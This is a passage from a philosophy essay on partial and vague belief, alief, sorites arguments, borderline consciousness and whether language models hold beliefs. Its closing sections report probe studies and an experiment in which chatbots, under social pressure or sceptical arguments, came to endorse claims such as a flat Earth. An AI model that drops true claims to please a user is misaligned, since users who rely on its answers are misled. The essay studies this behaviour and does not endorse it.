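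Forgetting is the easiest case for a theory of storage because it involves only one belief. Schwitzgebel describes a harder case in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment, her grading is biased, and a black job applicant has to do more than a white one to convince her that he is clever. She may know all this about herself and try to change. Schwitzgebel says that she neither simply believes that the races are equally intelligent nor simply fails to believe it.

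Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person like Juliet has two contradictory beliefs, stored in separate parts of the mind. One guides her speech and deliberate plans, and the other guides her less reflective behaviour. People can have contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel, but he had not put these beliefs together. Schwitzgebel replies that we understand the claim that Juliet believes both things only when someone explains in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and that giving this explanation amounts to using his own account. This doesn't refute the two-belief view, because two separate stores would also explain why her responses divide as they do. His better reply is that early stages of vision contain representations that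 nobody believes, so a stored representation must be connected with the rest of the mind to count as a belief. If each of Juliet's two representations has only some of those connections, she may have two partial beliefs and no complete one.

Rowbottom suggests that an in-between state might just be a degree of confidence that is very sensitive to context. This seems plausible for Schwitzgebel's character Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and the next morning drives towards it as usual. It is less plausible that Juliet changes her mind from one situation to the next. She might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion, so both tendencies would be active at once. And if her belief depends on the situation, it is hard to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom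 could answer that her confidence at that moment is whatever it would be if someone raised the subject, but it would vary with who raised it and how.

### Alief

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, proposes that many conflicts of this kind are between a belief and an alief, her term for an associative, automatic and arational state. An alief typically links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors who stepped onto it believed it would hold them, or they would have stayed off, but some were terrified and clung to the side. Their alief linked the look of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to retreat.

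The visitors have not forgotten that the glass is solid. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in even as she explained this to him. A person can also have an alief without accepting what it represents, even in imagination. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles. They then labelled the bottles themselves, one as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink anything sweetened from the second bottle, apparently because the word "poison" put them off even though the label denied that there was any.

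Gendler says that her examples are not in-between beliefs, and this seems right about the walkway. A frightened visitor would still bet that the glass will hold and tell her friends that it is safe. She matches almost all of the profile, and her fear has an obvious explanation. Juliet's case is different. Schwitzgebel takes Gendler's view to imply that Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs, and objects that evidence shapes our automatic responses too. Someone who starts parking in a new place may, without thinking, turn the right way when leaving the office. But considered opinions often resist evidence, and Juliet's may owe a good deal to her politics. Her case also differs because her bias affects how she grades essays and chooses between applicants. Unlike a shiver on a glass floor, these are judgements, and a belief about people's intelligence ought to guide them.

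Schwitzgebel admits that his case for describing Juliet as in between is partly practical. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he argues that to fully believe something a person must "walk the walk", because how people live matters most when we ask what they believe. A philosopher who reserves "belief" for considered judgement could agree with Schwitzgebel on every fact about Juliet, but would say that she believes in equality and fails to live up to it.

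### Partly holding a belief and partly being a believer

These people are in between about one belief, but they have many others. Juliet believes that she teaches philosophy, and Ellen knows a lot of Spanish. Even Mrs T, when asked whether an assassinated person dies, replied that she used to know all that. She could still think about her own knowledge, which is close to what Davidson requires of a believer.

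A threshold theorist can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about people who partly believe something. Davidson could say that at some stage of her illness Mrs T partly believed that McKinley was assassinated, and still deny that the dog under the oak believes anything to any degree. Schwitzgebel argues that in-between cases are compatible with all the leading theories of belief, and names Davidson among the philosophers whose approach allows them. He presents his account as a way of deciding whether a human being has one particular belief, and it can refer freely to her other beliefs and desires. Even if someone can partly have a particular belief, it doesn't follow that anything could partly be a believer.

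Moving from partial beliefs to partial believers requires a further premise. One such premise is that being a believer is nothing more than matching such profiles. Something that matched many of them in part but none of them well would then be partly a believer. Schwitzgebel reasons in roughly this way in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He says that an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer, since it would lack the experiences that belong to the profiles, and he introduces the term "belief\*" for what such an entity might have. This claim is about all of an entity's beliefs at once, and the cases of Juliet and Ellen don't support it.

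A threshold theorist can also question whether a simpler system matches any of the profile. Suppose a fridge says "there is beer in the fridge" when asked. Joe is disposed to say the same thing, so the fridge may seem to share one item of his profile. But Joe's disposition is to assert something, and Brandom would deny that the fridge asserts anything, just as he denies that the parrot does when it says "red". If so, the fridge produces the same words as Joe but has no part of his profile. Dennett would have less reason to deny that it has a small part. Graded and threshold theorists therefore also disagree about what makes a disposition belief-like, which has to be settled before we can count how many such dispositions a system has.

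Mrs T's last weeks also raise a problem for the graded theorist. She was still disposed to say that McKinley was assassinated, and she said it sincerely, but almost nobody thought she believed it even slightly. Schwitzgebel can allow for this, because he requires a match in the appropriate respects as well as to an appropriate degree. But if a woman who had once fully believed something did not believe it even faintly when one disposition remained, one matching disposition in a much simpler system is weak evidence that the system believes anything.

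## From thermostat to human in small steps: vagueness and the sorites argument

Mrs T lost her belief about McKinley little by little, and no single loss seems to have ended it. A similar difficulty arises when we compare different systems. Suppose we line up 1,001 of them, from system 0, a thermostat with a metal strip and a switch, to system 1,000, an ordinary adult human. Each system differs from the one before it by a tiny addition. System 1 might have a slightly finer sensor, and system 2 a second setting for the night. Devices like Dennett's enriched thermostat, which can see people shivering and order fuel, appear somewhere in the low hundreds. Systems that can hold a simple conversation appear much later, and the last few lack only some scraps of an adult's memory. Nobody could build this row, and 1,000 steps may be too few to keep every change tiny, but we can divide any step that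 looks too big into a thousand smaller ones without affecting the arguments below.

### One premise and two conclusions

The row lets us construct a sorites argument, which gets its name from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the first version to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never makes a heap out of something that wasn't one, so a million grains aren't a heap. We can argue about belief in the same way, starting with the human:

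1. System 1,000 has beliefs.
2. For every n from 1 to 1,000, if system n has beliefs, so does system n − 1.
3. So system 0, the thermostat, has beliefs.

We can also start with the thermostat:

1. System 0 has no beliefs.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if system n has no beliefs, neither does system n + 1.
3. So system 1,000, the human, has no beliefs.

In ordinary logic, the second premise is the same in both arguments, because if having beliefs always passes down the row, then lacking them always passes up it. Anyone who accepts this premise must therefore say that every system in the row has beliefs or that none does, and the premise gives no reason to prefer either answer.

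This matters for Dennett's remark that there is no magic moment between the thermostat and us. If he meant that tiny steps never make a difference, we could extend the row downwards by removing the thermostat's atoms one at a time until only a speck of metal was left, and the speck would have beliefs too. But Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs, and McCarthy denies that a stone has any, so neither can accept that tiny steps never make a difference. The remark is safer if it means only that no step stands out as the important one. On that reading, it doesn't show that thermostats have beliefs to a slight degree, just as the lack of a decisive step in going bald doesn't show that men with full heads of hair are slightly bald.

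But if the premise is false, then for some n, system n has no beliefs and system n + 1 has some, which sounds like a magic moment after all. Theories of vagueness try to explain how we can reject the premise without having to find that moment.

### Four ways to reject the premise

Epistemicists accept that there is a last system without beliefs and say that we can't know which it is. If it is system 412, someone who judges that system 413 has beliefs is right, but only by luck, because system 412 is so similar that she would have judged the same of it and been wrong. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks that the line depends on how speakers use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He also suggests that if speakers are as reluctant to apply a word to something as to deny that it applies, the word doesn't apply, because a statement that fails to be true is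 false. If people hesitated in this way about system 500, "system 500 has beliefs" would be false.

Epistemicism has the advantage of leaving ordinary logic alone, but even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. The sharp line it draws also does little to support threshold accounts, since it draws one for "bald" and "heap" as well. Burge's threshold is supposed to mark a difference that matters for explaining minds, but systems 412 and 413 hardly differ.

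Supervaluationists think our use of the word doesn't settle where the line is. We could acceptably draw it in many ways, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. For example, suppose we could acceptably count any system from 301 to 700 as the first believer. Then system 200 has no beliefs, system 800 has some, and "system 500 has beliefs" is neither true nor false. "System 500 either has beliefs or doesn't" is still true, because it is true wherever we draw the line.

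The same example helps explain why the steps look harmless. "If system 500 has beliefs, so does system 499" fails only if we make system 500 the first believer, so it holds on 399 of the 400 lines. No single step is false, but the claim that every step holds is false, because one step fails wherever we draw the line. It is therefore true that some system is the first believer, but not true of any particular system that it is the first. Supervaluationists say there would be a sharp boundary only if it were true of a particular system. Their critics find it hard to understand how "some system is the first" could be true otherwise.

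Degree theorists allow sentences to be partly true. The simplest assignment gives "system n has beliefs" the value n/1,000, so it is completely false of the thermostat, half true of system 500 and completely true of the human. In a logic that goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is completely true unless B is less true than A. If A has the value a and B has the lower value b, the statement has the value

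1 − (a − b).

The conditional "if system 500 has beliefs, so does system 499" is true to degree 1 − (0.500 − 0.499), or 0.999, and all the other steps have the same value. We accept each step because it is so nearly true, but each one loses 0.001, and over 1,000 steps the losses add up to 1, which takes us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the argument. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, this one is valid, but not all of its premises are completely true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machina proposed that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. The argument is invalid on his definition, because every premise has a value of at least 0.999 and the conclusion has a value of 0.

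A more serious difficulty is the usual rule for "and", which gives "A and B" the lower of the values of A and B. "System 500 has beliefs and it doesn't" then comes out half true, although most people would call it a contradiction and completely false. "System 499 has beliefs and system 500 doesn't" has the value 0.499, which is just as strange, since system 500 has everything that system 499 has and a little more. Supervaluationists count both sentences as false, because no acceptable line makes either one true. Dorothy Edgington's version of degree theory keeps ordinary logic by denying that the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts.

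We also need a reason to choose n/1,000. McCarthy would object that it gives the thermostat no beliefs at all. Davidson might prefer values that stay at 0 until system 300, rise evenly to 1 at system 700 and then stay there. Each step in the middle would lose 1/400, or 0.0025, and the other steps would lose nothing. Degree theory works equally well with these values, which describe a gradual threshold. We can use it to reason with degrees of truth once we have them, but not to determine whether thermostats have beliefs to a small degree or not at all.

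Contextualists think the line between systems with beliefs and systems without them shifts with the context. System 450 may seem an obvious believer when compared with system 50, but not when compared with a person. Hyde and Raffman (2018), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, include comparison classes, purposes and standards of application among the things that can make up a context. Raffman also describes what may happen when someone judges each system in the row in turn. At some point, say at system 430, the person switches from "no beliefs" to "beliefs". Their standards change with the switch, so if asked again about the last few systems before 430, they would now say that those systems have beliefs too. Although the verdicts change along the row, the person never judges two neighbours differently by the same standard.

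Critics reply that this explains how people behave when questioned, while the puzzle is about the systems themselves, whether or not anyone is being questioned. Jason Stanley adds that the argument can be stated in one sentence: if that one has beliefs then that one does too, and so does that one, and so on. If "has beliefs" works like "now", it must keep one meaning throughout the sentence. Raffman answers that it could work like "big", since we can say that an elephant is big and so is a flea, meaning that each is big for its kind. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that every verdict is correct in some context. There may, for example, be no ordinary conversation in which a man with a full head of hair counts as bald.

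Raffman later proposed that, even within one context, there are many permissible places to stop applying a vague word. One person may stop saying "no beliefs" at system 412 and another at system 430, and neither has made a mistake. This seems to match how people use such words, though it leaves open how early or late someone could stop before we would correct her.

That problem affects the other theories too. The example of 400 lines put sharp boundaries at systems 300 and 700, but a last system that clearly lacks beliefs is no more plausible than a last system that lacks them. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Mark Sainsbury concluded that vague words have no boundaries of any kind, and that a thing falls under a vague word more as something is attracted to a magnetic pole than as a letter fits a pigeonhole.

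### What a blurred threshold would look like

On all four theories, the premise about small steps is false or at least not completely true, so the thermostat and the human can still be as different as they seemed before the argument. The lack of an identifiable first believer is therefore no objection to a threshold account. Someone who thinks that belief requires inference needs some systems that clearly make inferences and some that clearly don't, but she doesn't need a sharp boundary between them. Likewise, Burge can hold that representation begins with perception even if Taylor is right that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a mental episode is perception.

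Vagueness doesn't support threshold accounts either. What would support them is several abilities changing together over a short stretch of the row, as the properties of water do when it freezes. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that many properties change together when water becomes ice: you can cut a block out of it, rest a coin on it or hurt your toe by dropping it. Seen closely enough, the change still passes through intermediate states. Suppose the abilities to draw inferences, correct mistakes and use information for new purposes all went from almost nothing to nearly complete between systems 400 and 420. Belief would then have a real threshold, even if nobody could place it more exactly. A graded account would describe the row better if the first ability began to develop around system 200, the second around 500 and the third around 800, and each grew slowly.

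Since the row is imaginary, we could arrange it so that these abilities develop together or separately, unless they depend on one another. Davidson thought that belief, desire and intention do depend on one another, which is partly why he found no vocabulary for the middle of the row. The experiments with rats and jays suggest that at least some of the abilities can appear separately. This evidence supports a graded account better than the smallness of the steps does, because the steps can be small in either arrangement.

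Vagueness is distinct from gradability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A term is gradable if things can have more or less of what it describes. "Tall" is both, but a term can be one without being the other. Schwitzgebel's example of having money is gradable but hardly vague. People can have a little money or a lot, but, a few odd cases aside, there is a clear difference between having a cent and having nothing. "Vehicle" seems to be vague without being gradable. Cars, lorries and bicycles all seem to be vehicles equally, but a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case, and so is a piece of cardboard that a child is using as a sled.

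Evidence that belief is gradable doesn't show that it is vague, and vice versa. Belief is gradable if system 900 has more beliefs than system 600, and it is vague if nobody could say whether system 350 has any beliefs, even knowing everything else about it.

### A rat, a chess program and more than one route

A sorites argument needs a series ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies, such as height for "tall". So far we have assumed that belief has such a dimension, and that each system in the series is a little further along it than the last. Comparing a rat with a chess program shows why this assumption is doubtful.

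The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment changed how they used what they had learned about a lever once they no longer wanted the pellets. A rat can also see, hear, smell and find its way around, but it probably can't follow a long chain of reasoning. If search counts as inference, a chess program can infer the consequences of a move many turns ahead, including positions that will never occur. But it typically receives information only as a list of moves, and uses it only to choose the next one.

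We could try to decide which is closer to having beliefs by scoring each from 0 to 10 on three dimensions. The scores below are invented, and the thermostat is included for comparison.

| | Kinds of evidence | Range of uses | Inference | Average | Average with inference counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Rat | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Chess program | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |

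The rat ranks above the program if the three dimensions count equally, but below it if inference counts double. As with the rat and the jay, neither is closer to having beliefs unless something determines the weights. The thermostat still ranks last, because it does no better than the other two on any dimension and worse on at least two. So we can rank some systems against each other, but not all of them.

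Colour is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, we may be unable to say which is redder, and that this is a problem for theories that rank all degrees of truth in a single order. Using n/1,000 as the value raises the same problem, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A graded account doesn't require such numbers, but without them its defenders can't always say how much of a believer something is.

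There would also be many routes from the thermostat to the human. On one route, the senses and a variety of uses might develop first, as in something like the rat. On another, inference might develop first, as in something like the chess program. The philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness about how much of a feature a word requires from vagueness about which combination of features it requires. "Believes" seems vague in both ways. We could settle how much inference is enough and still not know whether plenty of inference can make up for having hardly any senses.

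Papineau, as Schwitzgebel reports, describes another kind of indeterminacy. The Inuit had a traditional word for whale oil, and at some point traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like it. The old word applied to the new product if it meant anything that looked and worked that way, but not if it meant a substance with a particular chemistry or origin. Perhaps nothing in how people had used the word settled which it meant. Papineau used the example to argue that it is indeterminate which property "conscious" refers to, but it may fit "believes" better. Until recently, nearly everything that people called a believer had senses, needs and a body as well as a capacity for inference. If past usage doesn't settle which of these the word requires, the chess program is more like the petroleum product than like a case halfway along a scale, and dividing the steps more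 finely wouldn't help us classify it.

### Is consciousness either on or off?

Some philosophers think consciousness is an exception to all this. A creature is conscious, in their sense, if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is something it is like to feel a pinch. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. He accepts that consciousness comes in degrees of intensity, but denies that "this creature is conscious" could be a borderline case or true to an intermediate degree.

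Michael Antony argues for the same conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), by proposing conditions that we must meet to conceive of borderline cases of anything. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, we can conceive of a borderline bald man because we can imagine a series of men with less and less hair, but nothing seems to play the role of hair for consciousness. Having a point of view can't play that role, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of active neurons can't either, because dependence on neurons isn't part of our concept of consciousness. Antony had already argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if this concept is both sharp and correct, then common theories that identify or correlate consciousness with complex physical or functional properties are false, since those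 properties are vague.

Simon's own argument assumes that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. If we learn that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall" in some contexts. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like people but have no consciousness. If zombies are conceivable, no physical description can show us that a creature is even a borderline case of consciousness, because we could always conceive of something that fits the description and has no consciousness at all. Describing a creature's experiences doesn't help either. Someone who is falling asleep may have fainter and fainter experiences, but there could still be a definite last one.

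Michael Tye thinks consciousness ought to be vague if it depends on how a brain is organised, but he can't conceive of a borderline case. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* puts this intuition much as Simon does: even a dim light is definitely a light. Tye's solution is that all matter has a sharp, basic property, which he calls consciousness\*, and that a creature is conscious when matter with this property is organised in the right way. Only the organisation can then be vague.

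Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness has borderline cases. He gives four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two as extreme, then considers two versions of the sharp line. If a lot of consciousness appears all at once, we would expect much else in the brain or in behaviour to change with it. We don't always find such a change when people fall asleep or wake up, as infants develop, or when we compare animal species. If only a speck of consciousness appears, it is hard to say which creature would have just a speck. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. David Chalmers followed similar reasoning down to very simple systems, such as a thermostat that distinguishes only "too cold" from "okay".

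He replies that Antony, Simon and Tye set an impossible test. They want to imagine what a borderline state would be like, but there is nothing that such a state is definitely like. Similarly, a filter that showed only definitely bald people would hide anyone who was borderline bald. He adds that people in 1500 had a usable concept of gold without knowing what gold was, so their intuitions about which cases were borderline were not a good guide. Our concept of consciousness may be incomplete in a similar way.

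This is a good answer to the argument from imagination. The positive case for borderline consciousness is less secure, because it assumes that consciousness has a natural basis that itself comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that someone certain that consciousness is all or nothing could reject that assumption instead. But few people who accept the assumption have a reason to expect a sharp line.

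### Why belief is different

Even if Antony and Simon are right about consciousness, their arguments don't easily carry over to belief. Simon says his argument relies on a very special feature of consciousness, the lack of connections in meaning between physical descriptions and descriptions of experience. He adds that we have no reason to expect the same gap in most other cases. Descriptions of belief do have many such connections. If we learn that Joe would go to the fridge for a Budweiser but would deny that he had any beer, we can see, without imagining what it would be like to be him, why he is a borderline case of believing that there is beer in the fridge. We can also name something that plays the role hair plays in baldness, such as how many of the relevant inferences he would make.

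Schwitzgebel writes in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis allows borderline cases. This is much less controversial for belief than for consciousness.

If belief required consciousness, and consciousness began exactly at system 350, every earlier system would definitely lack beliefs. Belief could still be vague above that limit. System 400, for example, could be a borderline believer if it were conscious but only partly met the other requirements. If consciousness is only one part of a believer's profile, as on Schwitzgebel's account, it would not set even a lower limit, because a system without it could still match other parts of the profile.

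Content may provide another connection. Sebastián (2015), in *Borderline Experiences One Cannot Undergo*, discusses representationalism, the theory that what an experience is like depends entirely on its intentional content. Its supporters often combine it with a teleological theory of content, and Sebastián remarks that philosophers have paid little attention to how the two fit together. Functions presumably evolve gradually, so an animal could have a state that had only just begun to acquire the function that would give it content. If it were borderline whether the state had content, and every other condition for experience were met, it would seem to be borderline whether the animal had an experience. Someone who accepts both theories and holds that consciousness has a sharp boundary would have to explain why this can't happen. The intuition about the light could count against one of these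 theories, but it is a weak reason to think that functions, and therefore content, begin sharply.

Vagueness about whether a system represents anything is also different from vagueness about what it represents. Someone can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles, but she definitely imagines a hen. The dispute over frogs and flies likewise concerns only what the frog's state represents, so it doesn't make the frog a borderline case of having intentionality.

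### If vagueness is in language

Many philosophers think that vagueness belongs to words, not to the things they describe. On this view, nothing about system 500 itself is vague, and people just haven't decided whether "believes" applies to it. Prinz, in *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology*, describes an alternative on which a predicate is indeterminate because the property it refers to is indeterminate. The property of having beliefs would then have no exact boundary, and there would be borderline believers even if nobody had ever had a word for belief.

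The linguistic view raises a difficulty when applied to "believes". On this view, the word is vague because speakers haven't decided where to draw the line. But those speakers must mean something by the word, and meaning something seems to require intentionality. So the view's explanation of why it is vague whether system 500 has intentionality presupposes that somebody has it.

We can use a language we already understand to ask how far the word "believes" extends, just as a person can use her own eyesight to find out whether a mole can see. We know, or at least assume, that the speakers are at the human end of the row and that the doubtful cases are elsewhere. The circularity would be a problem only for someone who wanted to explain what intentionality is by starting with language.

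Paul Grice's followers instead explain the intentionality of language by the intentionality of thought. Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, argues that their programme fails because it can't account for what speakers mean by vague utterances, and almost everything people say is vague. He thinks every other existing theory of meaning has the same problem. If he is right, anyone who locates vagueness in language would still have to explain what a speaker has in mind when she uses a vague word.

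The linguistic view also makes it harder to accept the sorites argument that starts from the thermostat and concludes that people have no beliefs. The argument depends on the word "believes" having a meaning, and if nobody believed anything, it would be hard to see how anyone could have given it one. An eliminativist could reply that brain states of some other kind give words their meanings. She would then have to say which states do this, and we could build another row of 1,001 systems and ask where those states begin.

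## Language models measured against each standard

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they give the model the beginning of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeat this across an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. When the finished model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list at each layer.

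A language model might predict text better if its activations marked which sentences were true. Researchers look for such a marker with a probe, a small separate program. They run many true and false sentences through the model and train the probe to tell them apart using only the activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is high enough. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with truth, though it may not be anything like a belief.

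### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether such a marker resembles a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion by degrees, and the better it does, the more helpful they think it is to treat it as a belief. They look inside models because the usual behavioural tests work badly on them. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but a model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for money.

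Accuracy requires the marker to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France, because those beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to check online. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored highly on sentences like "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50 per cent if half the sentences were true. A probe that detected only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together would fail in this way, because it would classify "Paris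 is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same way.

Coherence rules out that sort of failure. If a probe assigns 0.9 confidence to a sentence, it should assign about 0.1 to its negation. It should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and give the same result for paraphrases. But coherence alone is too weak, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, and a probe might detect that instead of what the model believes. In 2022, Burns and colleagues built a method mainly on coherence, and it too was unreliable on sentences with negations.

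Uniformity requires the same way of reading the marker to work for cities, numbers and plants. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also admit that they want uniformity partly for researchers' convenience, since a model could track truth piecemeal in a way that nobody knew how to read. So a lack of uniformity may be better evidence that a model's beliefs are hard to find than that it has none.

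Use requires the model to rely on the marker when it produces its output. The clearest example is a 2023 experiment that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes in detail. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

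Testing whether a model uses a marker of truth is harder, because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers edited the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to mark it as false, and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it uses the marker. A comprehensive test would need many such cases, and no such test existed in 2024.

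In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They trained probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the residual stream as the central pathway for information. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, a better result for uniformity than in 2023. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism.

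This is the best evidence so far that language models contain something belief-like. Moderate coherence need not count heavily against it, since people are not perfectly coherent either. But the earlier probes failed on coherence, so it matters a good deal whether moderate coherence indicates an imperfect marker of truth or a good marker of something else. Outside researchers can usually probe only models whose parameters are public, so these results may not hold for the newest commercial chatbots.

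### Giving up the shape of the Earth

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must be stable over time. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tested stability by trying to talk models out of five propositions: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. Without offering evidence against any of these propositions, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it and criticised its style of arguing.

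The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had five fresh conversations about each proposition. They counted a model as giving way if, in any of the five, it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Every model gave way on every proposition. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and social pressure alone was enough. Some of the newer ones resisted social pressure, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, and gave way only after sceptical arguments or criticism of how they argued.

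Because one failure in five was enough to count against a model, the results don't show how often models give way. Suspending judgement is also much less serious than asserting that the Earth is flat. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may say that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and then count her change correctly. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, and they acknowledge that a model might be going along with the user without changing any underlying commitment. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it explained horizons and sunsets in a way that fit the claim, but it could have done the same for a story. A better test would be to ask the model afterwards to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, or to probe its activations to see whether the marker of truth had changed with its answer.

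The results do show that models' statements can depend on the conversation in a way that people's beliefs about arithmetic seldom do. This effect may vary with a model's size and training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families respond to users' expressions of belief, and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to go along with the context less.

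### Predicting a coding agent

On Dennett's standard, a model has beliefs if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works well for the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, which divide a task into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests, and revise the plan when something fails. If a test fails because a file is missing, we can predict that the agent will look for the file or create it. It could do this with many different commands, just as Dennett's stockbroker could order the same shares with many different movements. Nobody could make this prediction by inspecting the agent's billions of parameters, so ascribing beliefs is more useful here than for a thermostat.

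Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. They note that users set an agent's goals and that each session starts without memory of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's 2025 argument that current fine-tuning methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They think the most serious threat to the claim that models have these dispositions is that a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour.

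One reply they consider is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. This would explain why a model plays chess in one session and writes poetry in another, but the models Sokol and colleagues tested reversed themselves within a single conversation. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal of pleasing the user and lies to achieve it. This fits the models that gave in to appeals to friendship, but not those that kept disagreeing when the user threatened to leave. If we explained both outcomes by changing the desire we attribute to the model, we would be treating it like Dennett's lectern, whose belief and desire somebody chose to fit what it was already doing.

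Bennett's unity condition gives a different reason to take these models seriously. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Othello model chooses moves partly through thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this may make its behaviour less psychological. But for Bennett, talk of belief is most useful when thousands of mechanisms produce one pattern. The Othello model may still not satisfy him, because he counts mechanisms by kinds of input and movement, and it has only one kind of each. A coding agent that can learn of a missing file from an error message, a directory listing or a user's complaint is more likely to satisfy him.

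### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can provide functions. Training keeps parameter settings that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Unlike mutations, the changes made in training are not random, but this hardly seems to matter, since a person's learning isn't random either. The Othello model fits Millikan's theory well. Its earlier layers produce a state, its later layers use that state to choose a move, and the choice generally succeeds only if a particular square is black. If someone edits the state so that the model treats that black square as white, the edited state is false.

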